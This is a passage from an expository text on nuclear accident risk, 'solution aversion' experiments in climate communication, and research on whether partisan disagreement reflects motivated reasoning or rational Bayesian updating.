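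Downer's argument is a good one against explaining accidents away, but it can be taken too far. Some accidents do have specific causes, and fixing them makes a plant safer. If critics accepted no improvement as evidence that reactors had become safer, they would be making the reverse of the mistake Downer attributes to the industry.

Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, found support for the views of both Plous's supporters and his opponents of nuclear energy. All three major accidents had precursors in earlier incidents, often at other plants or in other countries. The industry had acted on some of the lessons, but more readily when a change made plants more efficient than when it meant paying for protection, such as better flood defences, against an uncertain disaster. On the other hand, they thought that reviews of accidents dwelt on what had failed and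 sometimes neglected what had worked.

Blandford and May also warn against taking comfort from the phrase "once in a thousand years", which people used for both Fukushima's tsunami and a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France. The phrase describes the risk at one site. If there were 200 sites worldwide, such an event would strike one of them about every five years on average.

A clean national record can be just as misleading. In 2011, India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years of operation. Raju calculated that even 394 reactor-years without a major accident are weak evidence of safety. If Indian reactors averaged one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a far worse rate than the American goal, they would still have about a 67% chance of having none in that period.

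None of this overturns the comparison of nuclear power's death rate with coal's, which does not depend on engineers' predictions. But a death rate leaves out the homes, farms and businesses that people had to abandon around both plants.

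## How a proposed solution changes belief in the problem

Someone who dislikes the usual remedy for a problem has a reason to hope the problem isn't real. If people who value free enterprise doubt climate science because it can lead to regulation, as Douglas and Wildavsky's theory implies, they should find the same evidence more convincing when it comes with a remedy they like. Nuclear power is a useful remedy to test because hierarchical individualists tend to like it and egalitarian communitarians tend to fear it.

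### One climate report with two remedies

*The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea with a mock newspaper article in which a panel of leading scientists announced irrefutable proof of global warming, blamed carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and warned of drought, rising seas and fiercer storms. The panel called for "stronger anti-pollution regulations" in one version, and in the other for "broad scale commercial development of nuclear power" and the repeal of regulations that discourage investment in it. A control group read about a proposed traffic signal instead.

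People with hierarchical or individualistic values were more willing to accept that warming is happening, that humans cause it and that it will do harm when the panel recommended nuclear power. In a set of slides, Kahan, Braman and colleagues, in *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, also report how 750 people rated the risk of global warming on a six-point scale. The averages appear to be:

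| Article | Communitarians | Individualists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal (control) | 4.90 | 4.52 | 0.38 |
| Climate report, pollution controls | 5.08 | 4.30 | 0.78 |
| Climate report, nuclear power | 4.76 | 4.54 | 0.22 |

The gap between the two groups was much smaller with nuclear power than with pollution controls. The individualists' average was 0.24 points higher with nuclear power and the communitarians' was 0.32 points lower, so more than half of the narrowing came from the communitarians. The nuclear version therefore seems to have made the report somewhat less credible, or at least less urgent, to the people who usually worry most about the climate.

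The nuclear version also looks less effective when compared with the control group instead of the pollution version. Individualists who read about irrefutable proof and nuclear power were about as worried as those in the control group, who read about a traffic signal. On beliefs about climate facts, Kahan acknowledges that hierarchical and individualistic participants were least sceptical when they read no climate article. He replies that nobody can control what people hear, and that in a democracy they should get information in the form least likely to make them defensive. That is a fair reason to choose the nuclear version over the pollution version, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the nuclear version persuaded sceptics rather than just avoiding the harm the pollution version did.

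The two articles also differed in regulation, with more proposed in one and less in the article on nuclear power. An individualist might have welcomed the repeal of some rules while caring little about reactors. A version in which the government paid for the reactors and ran them would have helped to separate the effect of the technology from that of deregulation, since it would have kept the reactors and removed the appeal to free enterprise.

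The study is hard to examine more closely because the researchers released it as a working paper, and George Washington University's law faculty still lists it as one. Accounts of the sample size also differ. Kahan's later chapter gives 500 participants, while the slides give 750. *The Culture War on Facts*, a column published in Reason at the time, says that 1,700 people took the climate survey but that only some of them read one of the two climate stories. *Second National Risk & Culture Study*, a summary by Kahan's research group at Yale, the Cultural Cognition Project, gives a figure of 5,000, but this covers the whole programme, which included studies of vaccines, guns and terrorism.

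### Solution aversion

Solution aversion is the usual name for doubting a problem because one dislikes the solution people associate with it. The name comes from Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014). Campbell, then a doctoral student at Duke University, summarised the idea in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

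In one of the paper's four studies, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with quotations recommending either government regulation or free-market innovation. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reports that 17% of Republicans agreed with the science when the remedy was regulation, compared with 64% when it was the free market. Other reports give 22% and 55%. Either difference is very large for research on persuasion, where a few sentences rarely change the views of a third of a party's members.

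Campbell and Kay were more cautious than these percentages might suggest, writing that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science may be partly due to a conflict between their values and the best-known solutions. Different news sources and distrust of scientists could also contribute.

Their fourth study looked for the same reaction among people with liberal views on guns, using violence by home intruders as the problem. Bangor Daily News reports that liberals were much more concerned about such violence when told that gun control would reduce it than when told it would increase it. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives, which fits evidence from other experiments that both sides judge information more favourably when it suits them. The lower worry about climate change among communitarians who read about nuclear power may be another example.

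Campbell and Kahan disagree about the motive. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "not about being a part of a group" and comes from a person's own ideology. Kahan argues that people resist the evidence because accepting it could damage their standing among people who share their values. Both accounts predict that free-market remedies will make climate science more acceptable to conservatives, so neither of these experiments can show which is right. A better test would keep the regulation the same and tell some conservatives that their own side supports it. Kahan's account predicts that their doubts about the science would then ease, while Campbell's predicts that the doubts would last as long as they disliked the regulation.

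### Geoengineering and the two channels

Kahan and his colleagues developed their account into a theory of communication in which a message about a risk reaches people through two channels. One carries the message's content, which is the evidence and its implications. The other carries its cultural meaning, through cues that suggest to people whether someone like them can accept the evidence without betraying their values. Those cues might be an image, the proposed remedy or the speaker's apparent values. A clear and accurate message can therefore fail because of its cultural meaning, and more evidence will not fix that.

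*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory in the United States and England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset climate change, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The researchers expected it to appeal to hierarchical individualists because it presents climate change as a problem for human ingenuity to solve, whereas emission limits imply that industry is to blame.

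*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, an earlier working paper, describes the design most fully. In the summer of 2011 the researchers recruited 1,500 adults in each country and excluded 171 who had finished too quickly to have read the materials. Everyone else read an article adapted from real research. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so even if emissions stopped completely, the world would remain at risk for over a thousand years.

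Before reading it, each participant read one of three news stories:

- In the anti-pollution story, an invented academy of scientists responded to the research by calling for even stricter limits on carbon dioxide. The pictures showed smokestacks and a group of Indian women under a "Save the climate" banner.
- In the geoengineering story, the same academy called for investment in new technology as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The pictures showed machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and a flying vessel that sprays clouds to whiten them.
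- The control story was about making property developers pay for traffic lights.

Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how convincing the climate research was, and said how much they agreed that its authors were biased, that computer models like theirs were unreliable, and that policymakers should wait for more studies. The researchers combined the four answers into one score.

The gap between the two groups on this score was 0.37 standard deviations smaller after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story. Hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 standard deviations higher, and egalitarian communitarians, who had been readier to believe it, rated it 0.20 lower. For this comparison, the researchers counted everyone in the upper half of both worldview scales as a hierarchical individualist and everyone in the lower half of both as an egalitarian communitarian.

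Most of the disagreement remained. Averaged over the three stories, the researchers' formula gives a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between people one standard deviation above average on both scales and people one below. The change of 0.37 comes from the comparison between halves, which are less extreme groups, so dividing it by 1.4 would understate the narrowing. Even so, a change of that size leaves the two sides far apart. Polarisation was no lower after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. The gap in beliefs about climate change itself, as opposed to the quality of one article, did not differ significantly between the three stories.

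On its website, the Cultural Cognition Project says the result shows that people disposed to dismiss the research became more willing to credit it after hearing about geoengineering. This is true in comparison with people who read about stricter limits. The researchers defend that comparison on the grounds that real life has no control group, because people nearly always hear about climate science during arguments about what to do. They also argue that good communication should be judged by whether it removes needless antagonism, not by how many people it persuades.

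This standard is easier to accept for a disputed finding than for a sound one. If the climate research was good, the egalitarian communitarians who rated it lower had moved away from an accurate judgment. The researchers could answer that these readers had been giving the research too much credit because they liked the call for emission limits, but a composite score doesn't show what the right rating would have been.

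The experiment gives better evidence on whether talk of geoengineering creates a moral hazard, meaning that people who expect a technical fix stop caring about the danger. Some scientists worry that it does. Participants who read the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. The story did not have the immediate effect these scientists feared, but an experiment with one news story cannot show what years of advertising for such a fix would do.

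Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the experiment had a false premise because its news story misrepresented what scientists think of geoengineering. The study's summary calls geoengineering a "supplement" to cutting emissions, but the story participants read presented it as a better option than stricter cuts. Researchers often use invented stories, so the objection does not affect what the experiment shows about psychology, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the result. An accurate description of geoengineering, including its risks and its dependence on continued emission cuts, would be less flattering to individualists than the story in the experiment.

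The effect on hierarchical individualists, 0.17 standard deviations, was also far smaller than the effect on Campbell and Kay's Republicans. If opinions follow a bell curve, the Republicans' rise from 22% to 55% corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly five times as large. The studies had different participants and questions, so they are not direct replications. But the smaller estimate comes from 2,829 people in two countries and is probably the safer guide to the effect a single news story can have.

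### When a remedy is evidence

Campbell described solution aversion as illogical, because whether a problem exists should not depend on the proposed solution. That is true of the solution itself, but a reader can learn something about people from what they recommend.

Suppose Eve thinks a scientific panel is equally likely to be neutral or to be campaigning for regulation. A campaigning panel always warns of dangerous warming and always asks for regulation. A neutral panel issues the warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not, and when it does, it is equally likely to recommend regulation or nuclear power. Bayes' rule then gives the two recommendations very different weights:

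| What the panel does | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns and recommends regulation | 70% | 55% | 1.3 |
| Warns and recommends nuclear power | 20% | 5% | 4 |

If Eve starts by thinking there is a 50% chance of danger, the first panel raises her estimate to 56% and the second to 80%. She has no preference for either conclusion. She trusts the second panel more because a campaigner would not have asked for nuclear power. Someone who suspects scientists of working for the nuclear industry could reason the same way and trust the first panel more. Together, these two readers would produce much the same pattern as the 2007 experiment.

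The same suspicion could affect the liberals who read about break-ins. Anyone confident that gun control reduces violence has reason to distrust a source that claims the opposite, and therefore to doubt what it says about break-ins.

Eve's reasoning cannot explain why, in the 2007 experiment, individualists who read the call for pollution controls were less worried than the control group. Both of her likelihood ratios are above 1, so either panel should make her at least a little more worried than if she had read nothing. A reader could justify becoming less worried only by treating the warning as evidence against the danger, perhaps because it sounded like a desperate exaggeration. This result most favours motivated reasoning over ordinary distrust, but it comes from an unpublished study with an uncertain sample size.

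The geoengineering experiment also makes Eve's explanation less likely, because one group did the research and another recommended the remedy. Participants learned that the researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no connection with the academy in the news story, so they should have inferred little about the quality of the research from the academy's politics. They may still have lumped all climate scientists together, and the protest banner in the anti-pollution story would have made that more likely.

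The cost of a remedy might also properly affect people's answers. As with the decision to call a nuclear plant unsafe, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before taking an expensive step than before taking a cheap one. One of the four questions in the geoengineering experiment was whether policymakers should wait for more studies. A person who expects emission limits to be ruinous can reasonably say yes after the anti-pollution story and no after the geoengineering one, without changing their opinion of the research. This does not apply to the questions about bias and computer models, or to questions about whether the planet is warming. Separate results for each of the four questions would show how much of the narrowing came from the policy question.

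### From believing in the problem to supporting a policy

People who want climate action usually hope that belief in climate change will lead to support for policy. Rode and Ditto (2021), who reviewed experiments intended to win over conservatives and climate sceptics, distinguish this belief from support for policies and from willingness to change one's own behaviour. The main results of the nuclear and geoengineering experiments concern beliefs about the climate and the quality of evidence, and do not show that anyone became more willing to pay for lower emissions.

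Belief in climate change and support for climate policy tend to go together. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked over a thousand Americans about either a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. Belief accounted for about 40% of the variation in support among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. The researchers point out that belief may lead people to support a policy, but dislike of a policy may also lead them to doubt the problem, as solution aversion implies.

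The direction of causation matters for the nuclear framing. If belief in the science leads to support for policy, a sceptic who accepts the science after reading about reactors may later be open to a carbon tax. If dislike of the tax produced the doubt, the framing gives the sceptic a reason to support reactors, but the doubt may return as soon as someone mentions the tax, which opponents of climate policy have good reason to do. Neither experiment can show which happens, because participants answered the questions straight after reading.

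A sceptic who supports reactors but opposes carbon taxes could still help to reduce emissions, because reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide. Someone who wants lower emissions may therefore value agreement on a remedy more than agreement on the science. The same message would be a defeat for a campaigner who opposes both fossil fuels and nuclear power. Ronald Bailey, who wrote the Reason column and describes himself as an individualist, doubted that framing could end such disputes, because politics often produces losers however one describes the policy.

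More recent work has examined adaptation, a remedy that might offend conservatives less. Adaptation means preparing for the effects of climate change, such as by building sea walls, while mitigation means limiting the change itself, mainly by cutting emissions. People can support adaptation without accepting that humans cause climate change. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) compared Republicans' support for adaptation and mitigation under a preregistered plan. The published version, *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, reports two experiments. According to its full title, the preference depends on party and on how adaptation is framed, so even a remedy that requires no change from the oil industry does not have a fixed appeal.

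The two-channel theory suggests that offering several remedies at once could keep both audiences, because each group would find one it likes. Kahan and his colleagues make a similar recommendation, that people of diverse values should all see solutions they find congenial. But their experiments tested one remedy against another, and in both cases the remedy that reassured individualists reduced the other side's worry or confidence. A report that recommended both pollution controls and nuclear power might avoid that loss, or it might give each side something to object to. Support for nuclear power has risen in both parties since 2006, so the original article might put off fewer communitarians today.

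## Whether the results show motivated reasoning or something else

A conservative who tells a researcher that a climate report is unconvincing may have weighed it unfairly to protect a belief or a place in a group. They may instead have weighed it fairly and found it hard to reconcile with what they already believed. Or they may have found it reasonably convincing but said otherwise to show which side they were on, which survey researchers call expressive responding. The same three explanations could apply to a liberal who dismisses a reassuring report on nuclear waste.

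The difference matters to anyone trying to change minds. People who update their beliefs honestly should respond to evidence from a source they trust. If people are mostly answering to show loyalty to their group rather than to report what they believe, the public is less divided about the facts than polls suggest. Biased weighing of evidence is the most discouraging possibility, because even good evidence from a trusted source could fail to persuade people.

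Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed the climate research and concluded that it fits honest updating as well as motivated reasoning. In their alternative account, people want accurate beliefs but differ in what evidence they consider credible. This does not explain why one person finds a climatologist credible and another does not. The reason could be upbringing or news habits, but it could also be a wish to stay on good terms with friends.

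### Two honest readers

Suppose two readers both think a scientist is 80% likely to be competent. A competent scientist gets questions of this kind right 90% of the time, and an incompetent one gets them right half the time. The scientist then denies a claim that one reader had thought 90% likely to be true and the other 10%.

For the reader who was 90% sure of the claim, there is a 9% chance that the claim is true and a competent scientist wrongly denies it (90% × 10%), and a 9% chance that it is false and the scientist rightly denies it (10% × 90%). A competent scientist would therefore deny the claim 18% of the time, and an incompetent one 50% of the time. This makes the denial evidence of incompetence, and Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the scientist is competent from 80% to 59%. For the other reader, a competent scientist would deny the claim 82% of the time, so the denial raises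 the chance of competence to 87%.

| | Reader who was 90% sure | Reader who was 10% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scientist is competent, before | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the scientist is competent, after | 59% | 87% |
| Belief in the claim, before | 90% | 10% |
| Belief in the claim, after | 66% | 2% |

Neither reader's reasoning is motivated, but they began with the same opinion of the scientist and ended 28 points apart, much as people in the 2009 experiment divided over the invented climate professor. Their beliefs about the claim moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank from 80 points to 64. Whether a researcher found growing division or two people responding to evidence would therefore depend on whether the researcher asked only about the scientist or only about the claim.

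Two people who update their beliefs honestly on the same evidence can even move in opposite directions. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on global warming. Most people moved towards the scientists' view, but Americans who strongly supported unregulated markets moved away from it. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted the answers to a Bayesian network, a diagram of which beliefs influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. In their model, support for free markets affects both belief in human-caused warming and trust in climate scientists, and the movement away from the scientists' view results from active distrust among a small number of conservatives.

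Someone who thinks scientists are no more accurate than a coin flip should ignore their consensus. For a consensus to lower a person's confidence in a claim, that person must actively distrust scientists, believing they are more likely to announce a consensus if the claim is false, perhaps because people with a weak case have more need to appear united. If the person thinks an announcement is twice as likely when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is one half, and their confidence in the claim falls from 40% to 25%.

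The model shows that this reaction can be consistent with Bayes' rule. It doesn't show that the distrust was reasonable, or that people who reacted this way felt it before reading the message.

### What would reveal a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of inferring motivated reasoning to the two standard designs, which either reverse a study's result or change who endorses the same information.

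Both designs use random assignment, so the groups were alike beforehand. But the results show motivated reasoning only if assignment affected people's reasoning through the motive alone, and Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. Reversing a study's result makes the result less welcome to some readers, but also less plausible to them. Changing the endorsement may also change a reader's guess about whether the information is honest.

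It helps to measure what people believed beforehand, as Stagnaro and colleagues did in their numeracy experiment, but those beliefs may themselves come from motivated reasoning. Someone may be 90% sure of a claim because they have spent years favoring evidence for what they wanted to believe. If so, a researcher who adjusts for that belief removes some of the effect they are looking for.

A result that unbiased reasoning could not produce from any prior beliefs would be better evidence of a motive. A researcher could give people a message that should not change their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are, and test whether they treat it as informative when they like it. Alternatively, the researcher could change what people want without changing the evidence or what they know about its source.

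A third test is whether the reader judges the scientist consistently. After lowering the scientist's rating to 59%, the reader should apply that rating to the scientist's next statement, even if it is welcome.

### A message with nothing to learn from

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment around uninformative messages. About 1,000 Americans answered factual, numerical questions. One question stated that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low.

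Participants then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. It came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. They did not know which source had sent it and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and learns that the answer is higher. That would be welcome news, since it makes Obama's record look worse. But the Republican has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so the message gives no reason to trust the source more or less. Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' rule:

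**odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor**

The design fixes the likelihood ratio at 1 for everyone, whatever their prior belief about crime. A systematic difference in how people judge welcome and unwelcome messages therefore has to come from the motive factor, which is 1 for someone who reasons without a motive.

On the nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not. The gap was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The result was clear for eight of the nine political topics taken separately. Thaler lists climate change, where the question was about the scientific consensus, among the topics where the data support motivated reasoning.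 A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

People also trusted false messages more than true ones on political topics. This makes sense if motivated reasoning had already pushed their guesses too far in the direction they favoured before the experiment began. A message that the answer lay even further in that direction would then be both welcome and false. About half the participants were allowed to revise their guesses afterwards, and they more often moved away from the average guess than towards it, even though the messages were uninformative.

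This is stronger evidence of a motive than any experiment on invented experts or tables of crime figures, but the motive it reveals is weak. If the 9-point gap is centred on 50%, a welcome message multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and an unwelcome one divides them by the same amount. By comparison, the geologists' report in the waste store example had a likelihood ratio of 4. Still, ten effects of this size in the same direction would multiply the odds by about 6, enough to raise a belief from 50% to 86%, if a motive affected beliefs about the climate as much as it affected trust in these sources and nothing counteracted it.

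The design also relies on people understanding how to give a middle value. A Republican who expects 65 but writes 60 to avoid looking extreme has good reason to believe a message that the answer is higher. Thaler checked for such misreporting and found that it did not explain the results. The participants were online workers, 64% of whom preferred the Democrats, and none of the questions was about nuclear power.

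### Changing what people want

Bayes, Druckman and colleagues (2020) found in *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning* that both accuracy goals and directional goals, such as the wish for social connection, affected opinions about climate change. This supports the idea that motives matter, but it is hard to change a goal without changing anything else. Asking Republicans to think about belonging to their party also reminds them what other Republicans believe, and a person with no motive at all might treat those beliefs as evidence.

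*What Motivates Reasoning?* reports three experiments with a subtler prompt. It argues that politics feels like a debate, so calling something political puts people in the mood to argue. When information was labelled "political", people argued against it and their opinions moved further apart. Without the label, they showed no sign of wanting to argue. A one-word label gives readers little evidence about whether the information is true, so this is good evidence that the setting can supply the motive. The finding fits poorly with the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which telling people to read climate arguments from a political perspective narrowed the gap among the best reasoners.

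*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* describes experiments on the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, that also aimed to separate directional goals from confounding factors. As the title indicates, partisans did respond to evidence, but less so in a hostile setting. If that carries over to climate change, a reader could weigh the same report fairly in a classroom but less fairly during an election campaign.

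Some apparent bias may also come from difficulty with the arithmetic, as Yu and Opfer's experiment suggested. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people in Britain a table like the one about handguns, but on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. People did better when the right answer suited their outlook. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages beside the raw numbers reduced it substantially.

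If people fall back on their existing beliefs when the arithmetic is hard, that would explain the result without a motive, but the result does not rule one out. On Kunda's account, a printed percentage makes it much harder for people to build a credible case for the conclusion they want. Both accounts therefore predict that clear figures will help. Their predictions would differ for participants who had no prior opinion but strongly wanted one answer, and the table experiments include hardly any such people.

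### Paying for the right answer

Researchers usually test for expressive responding by giving people a financial reason to answer accurately. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans about topics such as unemployment and inflation under presidents of each party, and offered some of them a small payment for each correct answer. The payment reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum for admitting to not knowing, the gap fell by about 80%. Many people had evidently been answering to support their party rather than to report what they believed, or guessing in its favour.

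Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, found much less pretence. They also paid for correct answers, and they let people look for information first. Payment narrowed the partisan gaps only modestly and did not change which news sources people consulted. The two studies asked about different facts, and people may be more willing to drop a party line about an old inflation figure than about a dispute they still care about.

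Paying participants for correct answers has a further weakness on a subject like climate change, because the researcher has to decide which answers are correct and participants can guess what the researcher will decide. A conservative who thinks climate scientists are mistaken, but expects the survey to follow them, can earn the money by giving an answer they don't believe. This would narrow the gap in the paid group without making its answers more honest.

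Thaler's participants favoured their own side even though accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus. This is only weak evidence that they meant what they said, because the incentive was tiny. A person who privately puts the chance at 5 in 10 but reports 6 in 10 loses one point on average under the scoring rule. Each point added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning 10 dollars, so favouring the party in this way cost about one cent. Some of the 9-point gap could therefore be cheering for their party rather than sincere belief, though people had little obvious reason to cheer by rating an anonymous message.

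### What people say scientists believe

In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan changed the question instead of the reward. The precedent was a survey question on evolution. Among Americans with average scientific skill, about 80% of the less religious and 30% of the more religious agree that humans developed from earlier species. When the question begins "According to the theory of evolution", the difference disappears. Religious people know what the theory claims, and the question without those words measured whether they accept it.

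Kahan did the same for climate change with 2,000 American adults in 2014. When asked what they believed, 75% of those politically to the left of the average and 22% of those to the right said human activity is the main cause of global warming. The same people took a test of climate knowledge in which most questions began with a phrase such as "Climate scientists believe that". The two sides gave similar answers on this test. Most people on both sides knew that scientists attribute global warming to carbon dioxide. A conservative Republican with an average score had a more than 70% chance of saying that scientists expect coastal flooding.

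The two sides also shared many mistakes. Among people with average test scores, about 80% of liberal Democrats and 70% of conservative Republicans wrongly thought scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer. Only about one person in ten knew that melting the floating ice at the North Pole would not raise sea levels. Right and wrong answers were about equally common on whether nuclear power generation contributes to global warming. People who accepted human-caused warming scored no higher than people who denied it, and the highest scorers were the most divided over whether it is happening.

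Kahan calls this a measurement problem. He argues that a question about belief in climate change measures who a person is, and that the answers match other political opinions so closely that the question could serve as another item on a left-right scale. Survey researchers usually use "expressive responding" to mean holding one belief and reporting another. Kahan instead thinks people reason for two purposes, to find out what scientists know and to be the kind of person their community respects, and that a survey question can prompt reasoning for either purpose.

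Most people taking the test correctly identified the dangers that climate scientists see, but also attributed to them dangers they don't see. Kahan infers that climate change frightens people of every outlook, and that they answered from that feeling. The results also allow a less flattering interpretation, because a conservative who regards climate scientists as alarmists would also say that they predict floods, skin cancer and anything else unpleasant. Such a person would score well on floods without having learned any climate science or fearing climate change.

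The results are also hard to reconcile with the 2009 survey, in which few hierarchical individualists said that most experts accept human-caused warming. People who know what climate scientists believe should have said so. Kahan suggests that someone with a sceptical identity hears a question about "scientific consensus" as an insult and answers accordingly. He may be right, but that would weaken the biased-counting explanation, which assumes that the survey answers were sincere.

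The test can't show whether conservatives privately accept what scientists say. Some may, while others know the scientists' view and reject it, as a person can describe a religion accurately without belonging to it. A bet on the average temperature over the next ten years would reveal more, because measured temperatures would decide the outcome and participants wouldn't have to guess which experts the researcher trusts.

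### A German scale of accuracy and bias

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they can't say how biased any one person is. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tried to measure bias in individuals and to keep it separate from how much people know. They asked two samples of German adults, of 446 and 1,359 people, to judge short factual claims as true or false. The final scale has twenty claims, half on climate change and energy and half on migration and crime. The examples on climate and energy include:

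| | Correct answer suits the left | Correct answer suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Summer Arctic ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today | An electric vehicle takes more energy to make than one with a combustion engine |
| False claim | Germany emits significantly less carbon dioxide per person than China | Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year |

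Accuracy is a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Bias is the difference between how well the person does in the two columns:

**b′ = z(share correct where the answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)**

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who gets 80% correct in the right-hand column and 60% correct in the left-hand one scores 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59, a bias to the right. A negative score means a bias to the left. Each column mixes true and false claims so that a person doesn't look biased just because they tend to answer "true".

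Political knowledge was only weakly related to bias. In the larger sample, people who knew more about politics leaned slightly to the left on the climate claims (a correlation of −0.16), and their bias in either direction was slightly larger (0.14). Education was unrelated to the overall size of bias. Stolp and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that bias comes from ignorance. Correlations this weak also give little support to the view that knowledge makes people better at deceiving themselves.

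People who leaned left on climate also tended to lean left on migration, with a moderate correlation of 0.35. But the size of a person's bias on one subject was only weakly correlated with its size on the other (0.10), which doesn't suggest a general trait of being biased.

Values predicted bias better than party did. After the researchers accounted for age and sex, party identification explained 28% of the variation in bias, and adding values explained another 18%. When they entered values first, values explained 44% and party added only 2%. Values and party are easier to separate in Germany than in the United States because Germany has several large parties. Stolp and colleagues conclude that party loyalty can't fully explain the bias.

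The comparison favoured values, however, because the statements used to measure them included opinions about the subjects of the test. One was "Climate change worries me", and another expressed worry about more foreigners coming into the country. The result is also not strong evidence against identity-protective cognition, which concerns other groups as well as parties. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups, and treats political and cultural outlooks as rough indicators of the smaller circles whose opinion matters to them.

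A score of zero also doesn't mean that a person is unbiased, because the claims whose answers suit the left and those whose answers suit the right may not be equally hard. In the first sample, people got an average of 63% right on the climate claims that suited the left and 55% on those that suited the right. On migration and crime, the figures were 52% and 76%. The average German therefore looks biased to the left on climate and to the right on migration and crime, perhaps only because of which claims the researchers chose. The scale is more reliable for comparing people than for measuring how biased any one person is. The researchers also kept only claims on which left-leaning and right-leaning people answered differently, so the scale can't show how common such differences are.

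The participants judged claims without seeing any evidence. Someone who reads left-wing newspapers will have seen more of the facts that suit the left, so their score would show a bias even if they believed everything they read. Stolp and colleagues say that their design cannot identify the mechanism, and suggest paying participants for accuracy or varying the source of each claim.

### Is it irrational?

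Philosophers have asked whether people whose views move further apart after seeing the same evidence are making a mistake. According to the incentive argument, conforming to a group's views can be a sensible way to keep friends. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also be a sensible way to find the truth.

Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considered a person who examines unwelcome studies more closely than welcome ones. For example, a supporter of nuclear power might read that leukaemia is more common near a reactor, spend an evening looking for other explanations, and find a plausible one. The next day she reads a study that found no such link and does not look for its faults. How strongly evidence supports a conclusion depends on what other explanations a person knows of, and she now knows of one for the first study and none for the second. Given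 what she knows, it is reasonable for her to give the first study less weight, even though she examined it more closely than the second.

Kelly saw that this defence is weaker for people who know about biased assimilation. Someone who learns that she looks harder for faults in unwelcome studies should suspect that the welcome ones have faults she never looked for, and become less confident.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, used Bayesian networks to work out when two people can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. They sometimes can if the evidence depends both on whether the claim is true and on something else they disagree about, such as whether a source is honest. They can't if the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true and they agree on how it does. In an experiment, people tended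 to move in the directions the analysis predicted. Moving the "wrong" way is therefore not enough to show that someone is irrational, but this leaves open whether their belief about the source was sensible to start with.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) made the bolder claim that reasonable people can see their own polarisation coming. Ordinarily, a Bayesian can't expect to become more confident of something, because a person who foresees good evidence for it should raise their confidence now. Dorst's counterexample is a word puzzle. A coin toss decides whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word, so the chance of a word starts at 50%. Suppose a person finds the word half the time when there is one. They then find a word in a quarter of all puzzles and become certain. In the rest they find nothing, and someone who calculated perfectly would drop to 33%,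 which keeps the average at 50%.

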